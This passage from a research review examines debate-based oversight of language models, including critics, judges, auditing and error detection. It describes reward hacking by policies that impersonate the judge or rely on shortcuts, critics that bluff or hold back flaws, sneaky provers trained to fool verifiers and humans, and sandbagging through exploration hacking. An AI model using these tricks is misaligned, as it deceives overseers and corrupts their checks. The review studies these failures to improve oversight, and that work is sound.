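The standard judge could solve most of the problems, so it could often check an answer without help. To see what happens when the judge can't, Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weakened judge described earlier. Without a critic, the policy very quickly learned to exploit this judge by writing comments such as "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic slowed the decline in the policy's accuracy. Letting the policy answer the critic slowed it further, and the resulting policy was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

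Letting the policy rebut the critic made no difference with the standard judge, probably because that judge was already performing well. With the weakened judge, the critic had learned to bluff, and a rebuttal let the policy point this out. In one debate, the critic urged the judge to look closely at the policy's calculus but named no error. The policy replied that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

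A rebuttal could also help a policy persuade a judge to dismiss a sound objection to a wrong answer. In these runs the benefit of rebuttals seems to have outweighed that risk, since both the judge's verdicts and the policy's accuracy held up better with them. But the content of the rebuttals wasn't encouraging, because the policy learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic of misconduct.

### A policy told to give wrong answers

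In another set of runs, the researchers told the policy to plant a subtle mistake that would change its final answer, and to make the solution convincing enough to get past a critic. The policy still earned reward only when the judge accepted its answer. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but, with the standard judge, recovered to a similar peak with or without a critic. By late in training, the policy was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems properly.

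In these runs, it must have been easier for the policy to win the judge's votes with a correct answer than with the mistakes it could plant. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to always argue for the wrong verdict. The judge performed worse because the critic kept inventing errors, but the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debates.

This is a fairly mild test of whether hidden errors can survive, partly because the planted mistakes were often clumsy. The policy jumped to conclusions that its own working didn't support, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In one example it had to find the smallest whole number for which the number and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. It found no solution by its own method, but answered 1024 anyway. The judge first recalled, wrongly, that 1024 was the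 known answer, but then worked out that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and rejected the solution. A policy that could plant errors as subtle as the one about the cubic equation might have had less reason to abandon the instruction. Kenton and colleagues also call the test relatively mild, because it uses a prompt instead of misaligned behaviour learned in training.

### Critics that get correct answers rejected

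Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who used Qwen3-30B debaters and a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition questions. In the shorter debates, the policy proposed a solution and the critic attacked it. In the longer ones, the policy then replied and the critic spoke last.

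The policy's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate versions produced better policies than training without a critic, but worse ones than RLVR. With a copy of the Qwen model as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, which isn't surprising because this judge could classify answers almost perfectly before training began.

After about 50 training steps with the longer debate, however, the Llama judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained an error. It also learned to first say that the solution looked correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the policy could no longer reply. The Qwen judge changed in the same direction, but more slowly and less.

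Wells and colleagues blame the debate rules, under which the critic earns reward only by getting answers rejected, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic became adversarial too, even when instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely later.

A policy can keep improving while false rejections increase, but it learns more slowly. Suppose the judge gives one verdict on each answer and accepts correct answers only 10% of the time. A group of eight correct answers then has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting no acceptances. When that happens, all eight answers have the same score, so the algorithm learns nothing from them.

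At the extreme, the policy stops learning anything useful. Kenton and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in their preliminary runs without a word limit, probably because the verdicts carried very little information about which answers were correct.

The experiments by Wells and colleagues are less conclusive than those with Gemini. The main results come from one random seed. The researchers spent more time improving the debate prompts than the prompts for training without a critic, and they didn't test a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the policy learning to work within that limit.

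#### Why don't critics simply learn to tell the truth?

A critic that always pointed out real errors and admitted when there were none would be more useful to the judge, but debate doesn't reward it for admitting that a solution has no errors. Rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict would encourage it to do so. However, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained this way improved only slowly, even though another critic learned to classify the solutions reasonably well.

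Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is harder to learn to convince a judge of the truth than to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. This is a problem for exposing subtle flaws, because even a critic that can tell a solution is wrong may earn more reward from a general attack than from a careful explanation, particularly if the judge responds to both. The comparison between the two critics is rough, though, because their tasks differed and their rewards aren't on the same scale.

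### How many wrong answers survived?

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of correct answers it rejects.

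Swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives doesn't change the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), so a falling MCC doesn't show which kind of mistake is becoming more common. For the question of unexposed flaws, the kind of mistake is the most important thing to know. Kenton and colleagues don't report the two rates separately in the paper or its appendices, although they had to count both kinds of mistake to calculate the MCC.

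The reward helps to fill the gap. The judge's acceptance rate is (TP + FP) divided by the number of answers, and the policy's accuracy is (TP + FN) divided by the same number. Subtracting one from the other gives

acceptance rate − accuracy = share of false acceptances − share of false rejections

Without a critic, the acceptance rate rose while accuracy fell, so false acceptances must have grown relative to false rejections. With a critic, reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer, which suggests that the critic limited the growth in false acceptances.

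The acceptance rate, accuracy and MCC together determine how many mistakes of each kind the judge makes. The figures below are invented. In both rows, 75% of the policy's answers are correct and the MCC is 0.5.

| Answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45% | 8% |
| 60% | 18% | 26% |

By the measure in the paper these two judges are equally good, but the first lets through more than twice as many wrong answers.

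Wells and colleagues reported the share of correct answers that the judge rejected, which makes it clear that false rejections drove the decline in their runs. Their overall measure, the share of verdicts that agreed with the truth, detects false acceptances poorly when most answers are correct. Suppose 95% of the policy's answers are correct. If the judge goes from accepting 20% of the wrong answers to accepting 80%, agreement falls by only 3 percentage points. If it goes from rejecting 5% of the correct answers to rejecting 60%, agreement falls by 52 points. A drop that large could easily hide a large rise in false acceptances.

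At its peak, the policy trained by debate was wrong on 25.3% of validation problems, and the one trained by RLVR, which uses the reference answers, was wrong on 22.7%. The gap is only about 2.6 points, and some of it must come from noisy verdicts and slower training, so hidden errors are unlikely to have replaced correct answers on a large scale.

But it doesn't show how many of the remaining wrong answers the debate failed to expose. As in the earlier worked example, training can increase the share of mistakes that the critic misses. The policy could therefore be almost as accurate as one trained by RLVR and still make errors that are much harder for a similar critic and judge to catch. Testing this would require comparing the acceptance rate for wrong answers early and late in training.

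Kenton and colleagues report that in the late debate runs the policy no longer impersonated the judge, but it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared problems flawed. This gives some reason for concern, because both habits had accompanied high reward for wrong answers in the runs without a critic. They don't say how often either occurred during debate training or whether the judge accepted the answers. Their analysis was partly automated, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking debate prevents.

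Shortcuts are particularly hard to assess because they often give the right answer. Suppose a policy assumes that an expression is smallest when all its variables are equal, which is true in many competition problems. The judge has to rule on the final answer, so the policy deserves full reward whenever the assumption holds. A critic can object that the policy hasn't proved the assumption, but it will make the same objection when the answer is right. If the objection doesn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, the shortcut's wrong answers will earn about as much as its correct ones.

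### The word limit

Restricting the critic is the obvious way to reduce false rejections, but it may increase false acceptances. Kenton and colleagues enforced their word limits by reducing the critic's reward in proportion to how far it exceeded them. At 150 words, the loosest limit, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the policy's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

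The critic could still search for flaws in private reasoning of any length, but it had very few words to demonstrate them. The policy's solution had no such word limit. A wrong answer whose flaw takes 400 words to explain would therefore be relatively hard to expose, and training could make such answers more common.

There is little sign that the word limits kept the critic from explaining errors in these experiments. Runs with different limits had similar training dynamics and peak accuracy. If many errors could be explained in 100 words but not in 50, the runs with the tightest limit should have done worse. Competition mathematics is probably a favourable case, because one false step can invalidate a solution, and the critic needed only a few sentences to expose the mistake about the cubic equation. The results could also be similar because the judge wouldn't have made good use of a longer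 explanation.

The judge's instructions involve a similar compromise. They required the judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the policy might cite theorems that don't exist. This prevents some false acceptances, but it also rejects correct answers that cite a real theorem without proof. A developer can use rules like this to trade one kind of mistake for the other, but reducing both requires a better judge or a debate that gives the judge better information.

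Wells and colleagues suggest changing the rules so that the critic gains less from spurious attacks. The critic could receive a large penalty whenever the policy shows that an objection is spurious, or both sides could make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would produce a robust game or whether the critic would find subtler ways to exploit the judge. A penalty might also discourage the critic from raising a sound objection that it can't fully prove, such as the one about the unreliable search in the factory program.

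### Beyond mathematics

Both experiments used problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research.

When the task is mathematics, the judge can sometimes solve the problem itself, as the standard judge did about two-thirds of the time, and it can check a specific objection by calculation. A judge of a research proposal often can't do either, so its position is probably closer to that of the weakened judge. If so, the runs with the weakened judge are a better guide to open-ended tasks than the headline result. Debate still improved on the lone judge in those runs, but they were also about mathematics, where the policy could often find the right answer and defend it with a calculation.

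The limited evidence from such tasks is less favourable. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) asked judges to detect subtle sabotage in AI safety research. They did not train any debaters, and they found that debate gave little or no benefit over a judge working alone.

The gap between policy and judge was also modest in the Gemini runs. At its peak, the debate policy solved 74.7% of the validation problems, while the judge solved about 67%. Kenton and colleagues argue that this could resemble how developers will work, with each generation of models judging the next. A person judging a far more capable system would face a much larger gap and could find a smaller share of the system's errors alone.

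Measuring success would be harder too. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model in place of ground truth, and keeping it out of training so that the policy can't learn to exploit it directly. This could reveal tricks that work only on a weaker judge, such as impersonation. But the stronger model might miss some of the same errors as the policy and mark those answers correct. On mathematics, checking against reference answers catches a wrong final answer even if every model in the experiment accepts it.

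## Does training the critic against the policy expose more of its errors?

Training the critic alongside the policy makes sense because the critic can then look for errors the policy has only recently begun to make, whereas a fixed critic has the same blind spots throughout training. But a critic can't learn to expose a flaw it never finds, and experimental results differ on how much training the critic helps.

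### The case for training both

If the critic and judge stay fixed, an answer's average score depends only on the answer. Adding a fixed critic may give a much better reward than the judge alone, but training will still make the policy more likely to give any wrong answer that scores above the correct ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it.

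*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives an example with a simpler detector in place of a critic. The researchers trained policies on tasks whose reward could be hacked, and a classifier detected the hacking only under some conditions. When they penalised every case it detected, the policies ended up hacking at a high rate in ways it couldn't detect. A fixed critic could likewise push a policy away from errors the critic exposes and towards errors it misses.

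Arcadia Alignment writes the ideal form of debate training as

max over a of min over c of J(a, c)

Here a is an answer, c is a critique of it, and J(a, c) is the judge's score for the answer after reading both. The policy answers first, and the critic then picks the critique that lowers the score most. The best answer for the policy is therefore the one with the highest score after the most damaging critique. Here are some invented scores:

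| Answer | General attack | "The algebra is wrong" | "A case is missing" | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, with an algebra error | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, with a missing case | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Against a fixed critic that makes only general attacks, the policy scores highest with the answer that misses a case. If the critic learns to point out algebra errors, that answer still scores 0.90 and remains the highest-scoring one. The correct answer scores highest only once the critic can also point out missing cases. Training gives the critic an incentive to learn this, because it can gain the most reward by exposing the flaw in the answer the policy now produces most often.

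The formula also shows two problems that a better critic can't fix. First, if the judge ignored the objection about the missing case, the answer with that flaw would keep its high score whatever the critic said. Second, the minimum covers false critiques as well as true ones. If an invented quotation could lower any answer's score to 0.05, all three answers would have the same lowest score, and the game would no longer favour the correct one. The ideal works only if the best true objection to a wrong answer lowers its score more than the best false objection lowers a correct answer's score.

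### A critic learns only from flaws it sometimes finds

The minimum in the formula covers every possible critique, but training can only reinforce critiques that the critic writes. Suppose each critique has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the answer's flaw, and the algorithm samples eight critiques. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. The other 99.2% of the time, the algorithm reinforces whichever unsuccessful critique the judge found most persuasive.

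The policy gets its reward almost every time it makes the mistake, so the error can become common long before the critic has had a few successes to learn from.

The selection formula doesn't account for this problem. If finding the flaw raises the critic's reward by 0.8, the formula predicts that at β = 0.1 the share of critiques that find it will grow from 0.1% to about 75%. But 75% is the ideal end point, and an algorithm that never samples a successful critique can't move towards it. If each critique had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, about a third of groups of eight would contain a success, and the critic could learn quickly. Training should therefore help most with flaws that the critic already finds occasionally.

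The critic may also learn from one flaw how to find others. For example, if it learns to test small inputs on easy programs, it may find bugs in harder ones that it would never have found by luck. How well such skills transfer probably matters more than the odds of finding any single flaw.

Transfer is less likely to help when the policy and the critic share a false belief, such as a wrong date for a treaty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors. It recommends tying the evaluator to outside preferences or making the two actually compete, though competition alone wouldn't correct a false belief they both hold.

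### A test with best-of-n

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment studied the question in July 2026 by choosing among sampled outputs. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as judge. The method works like this:

1. For each question, the proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each one.
2. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and says in one word whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes", relative to "no", is the score J(a, c).
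3. Each solution gets a value. With an unoptimised critic, this is its average score over the critiques. With a critic optimised at strength m, it is the score the solution would get, on average, after the most damaging of m randomly drawn critiques.
4. To optimise the proposer at strength n, the method draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.

Because the outputs already exist by step 3, the researchers could vary the pressure on each debater separately. They could also add a rebuttal, with 20 samples for each critique, but this brought the cost to about $500 per question.

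The 28 questions came from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in the language Lean (miniF2F). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 got right in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, to leave room for improvement.

On the programming questions, optimising the proposer against the judge alone made it win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced this overfitting on both the programming questions and the Lean proofs. On the visual puzzles, optimising against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but was harmful on the proofs.

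However, optimising the critic made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. The results were similar with other judges and on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 got right only some of the time. On programs and puzzles, debate also beat a proposer with a larger thinking budget, so the benefit of having a critic didn't come only from using more computation. On proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

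#### Why did a stronger critic not help?

Arcadia Alignment doesn't treat this as proof that critic optimisation is useless. The questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too light, for the policy to start exploiting the unoptimised critic. The method is also poor at detecting small improvements. As m grows, each solution's value depends on fewer of its critiques, so the estimates get noisier just as the effect should get larger.

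The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, the stronger critic helped because it more often worked out an input on which the program failed. On the factory problem with the unreliable search, even the strongest critiques contained no such input, and optimising the critic made the results worse. The formula would lead us to expect this, because if no critique demonstrates the flaw, choosing the most damaging one just selects for rhetoric, which can count against correct programs too.

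A follow-up comment on the post separates the effect of averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques from the effect of keeping only the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect. Selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except on programs when there was also a rebuttal.

An invented example shows how averaging scores over many critiques could be enough to rank a correct answer above a wrong one. Suppose the judge always scores the correct answer 0.9, and scores the wrong answer 0.1 if the critique finds the flaw and 0.9 if it doesn't. If one critique in ten finds the flaw, the wrong answer averages 0.82. If the critic uses the best of ten critiques, it finds the flaw 65% of the time, and the average drops to 0.38. The correct answer ranks first in both cases, and best-of-n uses only the ranking. But if each answer got a single critique, and one critique in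 ten found the flaw, the two answers would tie nine times out of ten.

### Can this be squared with the DeepMind runs?

Kenton and colleagues concluded from their preliminary runs with fixed critics that training the critic was essential, whereas Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit of debate from a critic it hadn't optimised. Both findings could be right, because the two methods require different things of the critic.

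Reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward difference as well as its direction. In the example above, the correct answer leads by 0.08 against the ordinary critic and by 0.52 against the stronger one. At β = 0.1, the first lead multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 2.2 and the second by about 180. So a stronger critic could change the result of training a lot without changing which answer best-of-n picks.

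The rewards in the DeepMind runs were also noisier. The judge voted eight times on each solution but saw only one critique of it, whereas Arcadia Alignment averaged over fifty. A fixed critic might have done better in training if each solution had received several critiques. That would take fewer resources than training a critic, but Kenton and colleagues don't report trying it.

The most important difference may be that training can produce behaviour the original model almost never shows. Without a critic, the DeepMind policy learned to impersonate the judge in nearly every solution. Best-of-n picks among the original model's outputs for each question separately, so a trick like this can't build up and spread. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't study such tricks. A fixed critic may handle the original model's mistakes well but struggle with the policy's behaviour after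 several hundred training steps.

On this reading, a fixed critic should work well early in training and then lose its value. Some direct evidence for this comes from a method that doesn't send the critic's objections to a judge.

### When something outside the debate checks each objection

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a critic together on biographies and computer programs. The critic reads the policy's output and names one thing it expects to be wrong, such as a doubtful fact or a test case the program might fail. An external validator then checks only that point. For biographies, it compares the fact with Wikipedia. If the critic is right, it earns 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise, the critic earns 0 and the policy earns 1.

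The objective has the same form as the one above, with the validator's result R(a, c) replacing the judge's score. Since R is 0 or 1, its minimum over all possible checks is 1 only when the output passes every check. The critic gains nothing by bluffing, because the validator rejects false accusations. This removes the main problem in the debate runs, but it requires a validator that can settle each point.

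When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed nearly six times as many checks. Accuracy dipped slightly at first. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the critic raising minor or mistaken objections before it had learned to find real errors.

They also compared the trained critic with a fixed one, using a smaller model for the biographies:

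| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Trained with random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained critic is better, because the policy with the fixed critic improved its score partly by saying less. That description seems fair, but the policy with the fixed critic also made fewer factual errors per biography, so someone who cared only about the number of errors would choose the fixed critic.

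The critics' own records give clearer evidence. Late in training, about 81% of the facts that the fixed critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Roughly 18% of the facts in the finished biographies were wrong with either critic, so the fixed critic did hardly better than picking facts at random. This comparison is rough because the 81% and 60% figures come from training, while the 18% figure comes from test biographies. The policy had apparently stopped making most of the errors that the fixed critic could detect.

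The fixed critic declined in the programming runs too. The share of its test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, and its tests became small variations on earlier ones. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the policy's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. The final gap is two problems, so it is weak evidence that the trained critic made the policy better at programming.

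*RLAC* supports the claim that a fixed critic exposes fewer errors as the policy trains against it, but gives weaker evidence about how much this harms the policy. The result most relevant to debate is in the table's last row, where training on random verdicts left the policy slightly worse than no training, even though the critic was still learning. A debate judge is far more accurate than random verdicts, but the critic can influence the judge, and it couldn't influence the validator.

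### When does a critic improve a weak judge's verdicts?

In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, the critic reduced the rate of false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with letting the proposer argue alone. The rate of false rejections stayed about the same.

The debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, but this wasn't enough for debate to help in two of them. The benefit depended on whether the critic could classify answers better than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer, and whether the judge then checked the critic's points. Neither was true of the pairing between two gpt-oss models, where the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself fell from at least 67% without a critic to at most 31% with one.

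A fixed critic's advantage over the judge may shrink as the policy shifts towards errors that neither can detect, and continuing to train the critic might preserve that advantage. But the critics in this study could agree with the proposer, and debate training removes that option. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who had read the critic's response were almost exactly as accurate as the critic, which suggests that they relied heavily on whether it agreed or objected.

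Suppose half the answers are correct, and an untrained critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. An answer that draws an objection then has about an 89% chance of being wrong. If training teaches the critic to object to everything, that chance drops to 50%, the same as for any answer, and the judge has to rely entirely on the content of the objection. A judge whose weights never change may still treat the existence of an objection as evidence, which would help explain why trained critics get so many correct answers rejected.

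Training can help the critic find new errors and argue them more forcefully, but the critic also stops saying when an answer looks right. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede in their prompts, so they already withheld this information before any optimisation. That may be another reason why its results looked good without critic training.

### Training against deliberate deception

If a critic sees too few subtle errors to learn from, another model could produce them deliberately. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did something similar with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct, and then trained two kinds of prover against it. Both earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, but a "helpful" prover's solutions had to be correct and a "sneaky" prover's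 had to be wrong. They repeated this over several rounds, so each new verifier learned from the wrong solutions of earlier sneaky provers.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover became more accurate. As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. This confirms that a model trained to deceive a small verifier can learn to deceive humans too.

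Unlike the DeepMind policy that was only told to plant mistakes, a sneaky prover gets no reward for a correct answer. It therefore keeps producing increasingly convincing wrong solutions, so the verifier always has examples to train on.

However, the method needs ground truth, both to train the verifier and to reward the sneaky prover only when its answer is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few labels or none. Planted errors may also poorly represent honest ones, because a sneaky prover can break one step of a solution it knows to be right, but it can't deliberately plant an error that it believes is correct.

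### Critics that hold back

All of this assumes that the critic is trying to win. A critic could instead find a flaw and not mention it. This is most troubling when the critic and the policy share weights, because a misaligned model could then choose not to report flaws in its own answers.

When one model serves as both policy and critic, it gains nothing overall from being a lenient critic, because the judge's rewards for the two roles always add up to 1. Training also discourages leniency directly. The algorithm compares several critiques of the same answer, and if only one exposes the flaw, it reinforces that one. Even if the critic exposed the flaw in only 5% of its critiques, it would soon stop being lenient.

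Kenton and colleagues rely on this argument. They accept that AIs which were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge, so they plan to start with a model that doesn't collude and train it in a way that "locally precludes collusion", meaning that small moves towards collusion lose reward. The argument is reasonable, but it fails if the critic almost never points out the policy's errors, because training then has nothing to reinforce.

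#### Exploration hacking

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence what it learns. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions: the model almost never produces the behaviour the developer wants to reinforce, and it could if it tried. For example, a slightly different prompt or a small change to the model's weights might bring out the behaviour.

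The strategy works because common algorithms learn nothing from a group of critiques that all ignore the flaw and earn the same reward. To the developer, a critic that ignores the flaw looks the same as one that can't find it, because both have a low rate of objections.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on particular biosecurity or AI research tasks. Some of these models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore their performance, while remaining capable on related tasks. Monitors could detect the resistance from the models' reasoning or actions, and so could a test that added random noise to the weights. Supervised training on ordinary examples quickly restored the hidden skills. To restore a critic this way, however, the developer would need examples of good critiques of subtle flaws, which it lacks.

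These models underperformed because the researchers had trained them to. Jang and colleagues also tested leading models without such training and found that the models could reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration if they had enough information about how they were being trained. Acting consistently on that reasoning seemed to be harder. Exploration hacking is therefore a plausible future problem for debate, but there is little sign so far that it happens unprompted.

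#### A critic facing a liar

In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested how well training could correct a critic that was holding back. A fixed model answered multiple-choice questions and lied about half of them. The critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had to say whether it agreed. The researchers had first fine-tuned it to go along with the liar on health questions. They used only questions that the critic could answer correctly by itself, so ignorance alone could not explain why it accepted a lie.

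During training, the critic received a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. If it accepted a lie about health, a judge of strength c caught this with probability c. The critic then received 0 if it was caught and 1 if it wasn't, so accepting the lie earned 1 − c on average, compared with 1 for exposing it. With c = 0.1, exposing the lie earned only 0.1 more on average.

The critic initially caught 8% of the lies about health. With a perfect judge, it caught about 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still improving, while a critic without the special fine-tuning had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The weaker the judge, the further the fine-tuned critic lagged behind. Real language models acting as judges did slightly worse than artificial judges with the same catch rate. Brown and colleagues suggest this is because a real judge keeps missing the same questions, so on those questions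 the critic never learns that accepting a lie is a mistake.

The training algorithm favored the critic because it still discourages a response when every sample in the group fails, which blocks the easiest route to exploration hacking. An ordinary algorithm might have taken longer. But the critic was rewarded for correct verdicts, whereas in an ordinary debate it would get no reward for agreeing with an answer that the judge accepts. The closest equivalent in a debate is a judge that usually ignores true objections, since the critic then gains little by raising them.

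#### Two debaters told to underperform

In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters by self-play with shared weights. They began with a Qwen model they had taught to answer every question wrongly. During self-play, they instructed it to keep giving bad answers on health questions, about 14% of the total, and to answer normally on everything else. Accuracy recovered well on the other questions but much more slowly on health, and longer debates widened the gap.

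The gap between health questions and the rest depended on how often health questions came up in training. When they made up half the training questions, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health questions as on the others. The researchers had first suspected collusion, but ruled it out because the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions. The attempts to underperform were also unskilful, and judges usually penalised them.

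Brown and colleagues call the effect "generalisation splitting". On health questions, the model began by reasoning about how to underperform, and training it only on other questions barely improved its health answers. When the researchers removed the instruction to underperform, the same training transferred almost perfectly. These were small models answering short factual questions, but the result bears on whether a critic trained on common flaws can learn to expose rare ones. An ordinary critic may well manage this, but one that treats a topic as a special case could keep failing to point out flaws there long after it has learned to do so on other topics.

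## What can be done about errors that still pass the debate?

If training has favoured errors that the critic misses, the debate rewards will still look good, so a developer has to check some answers in another way. The most useful figure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, measured several times during training.

### Auditing answers that passed

The most reliable audit uses questions whose correct answers the developer knows but keeps out of training, as Kenton and colleagues did for mathematics. Open-ended research questions rarely have known answers, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest using either tasks that an expert can answer but a non-expert judge finds hard, or research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. A policy may still make different errors on these tasks than in real use.

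Even good ground truth contains mistakes, which badly distort counts of missed errors. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to review circuit designs written in the language Verilog. Six of the designs labeled buggy worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the missed bugs.

Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and an auditor mislabels 1% of the correct ones as wrong. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, it will accept about nine of the mislabelled answers and five real errors. Most of the apparent misses are therefore the auditor's labelling mistakes.

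A developer without ground truth can ask a stronger judge or a fresh critic to review an answer again. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in ChatGPT's answers. They ran it on training answers that a human contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT raised a problem, other contractors read the objection and reviewed the answer again. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers again without a critic, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the gap overstates its advantage, but the critic did find faults that the first raters had missed.

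A stronger auditor doesn't necessarily catch more errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had models read short Python programs. The faulty ones had passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. The standard auditor blocked 30.0% of the faulty programs in at least one of eight readings, while a stronger model from another developer blocked 3.6%. The stronger model also blocked fewer correct programs (3.3% against 16.0%). When Dong counted every criticism, including those the auditor rated too minor to block a program, the stronger model flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and the standard one 34.5%. The stronger model also raised more false alarms by this measure. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so model strength may not explain the whole difference, but the results show that a detection rate is hard to interpret without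 the false alarm rate.

### What can a clean audit prove?

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen answers that the judge accepted and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean audit 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. When the sample size n is above about 30, the formula gives a value close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. So if 300 audits find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 audits with no errors.

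This bound assumes that the auditor notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless the methods for detecting events were thorough. If the auditor notices a share s of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). An auditor that notices 30% of errors needs 1,000 clean audits to reach the bound that a perfect auditor reaches with 300. If s is zero, clean audits are no evidence of a low error rate, however many there are.

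The bound also covers only the policy that the auditor sampled. After further training against the same critic, the developer needs a new sample.

### Planted errors

To estimate s, a developer can plant errors and count how many the critic or auditor finds. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this.

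Because the contractors recorded each bug, the researchers could check whether a critique mentioned that bug. This matters in debate because a trained critic objects to nearly everything and would get a perfect score if any objection counted. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of them.

Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. More recent results vary widely. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real scientific papers. On astrophysics papers, the best system found about 71% of the errors, while two open-weight models trained for reviewing found at most 2.3%. GPT-5.5 on its own caught 80% of one kind of error and 22% of another. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115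 papers with one planted error each, the best reviewer found 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but left them out of its final review, so a judge in a debate would never have heard about them.

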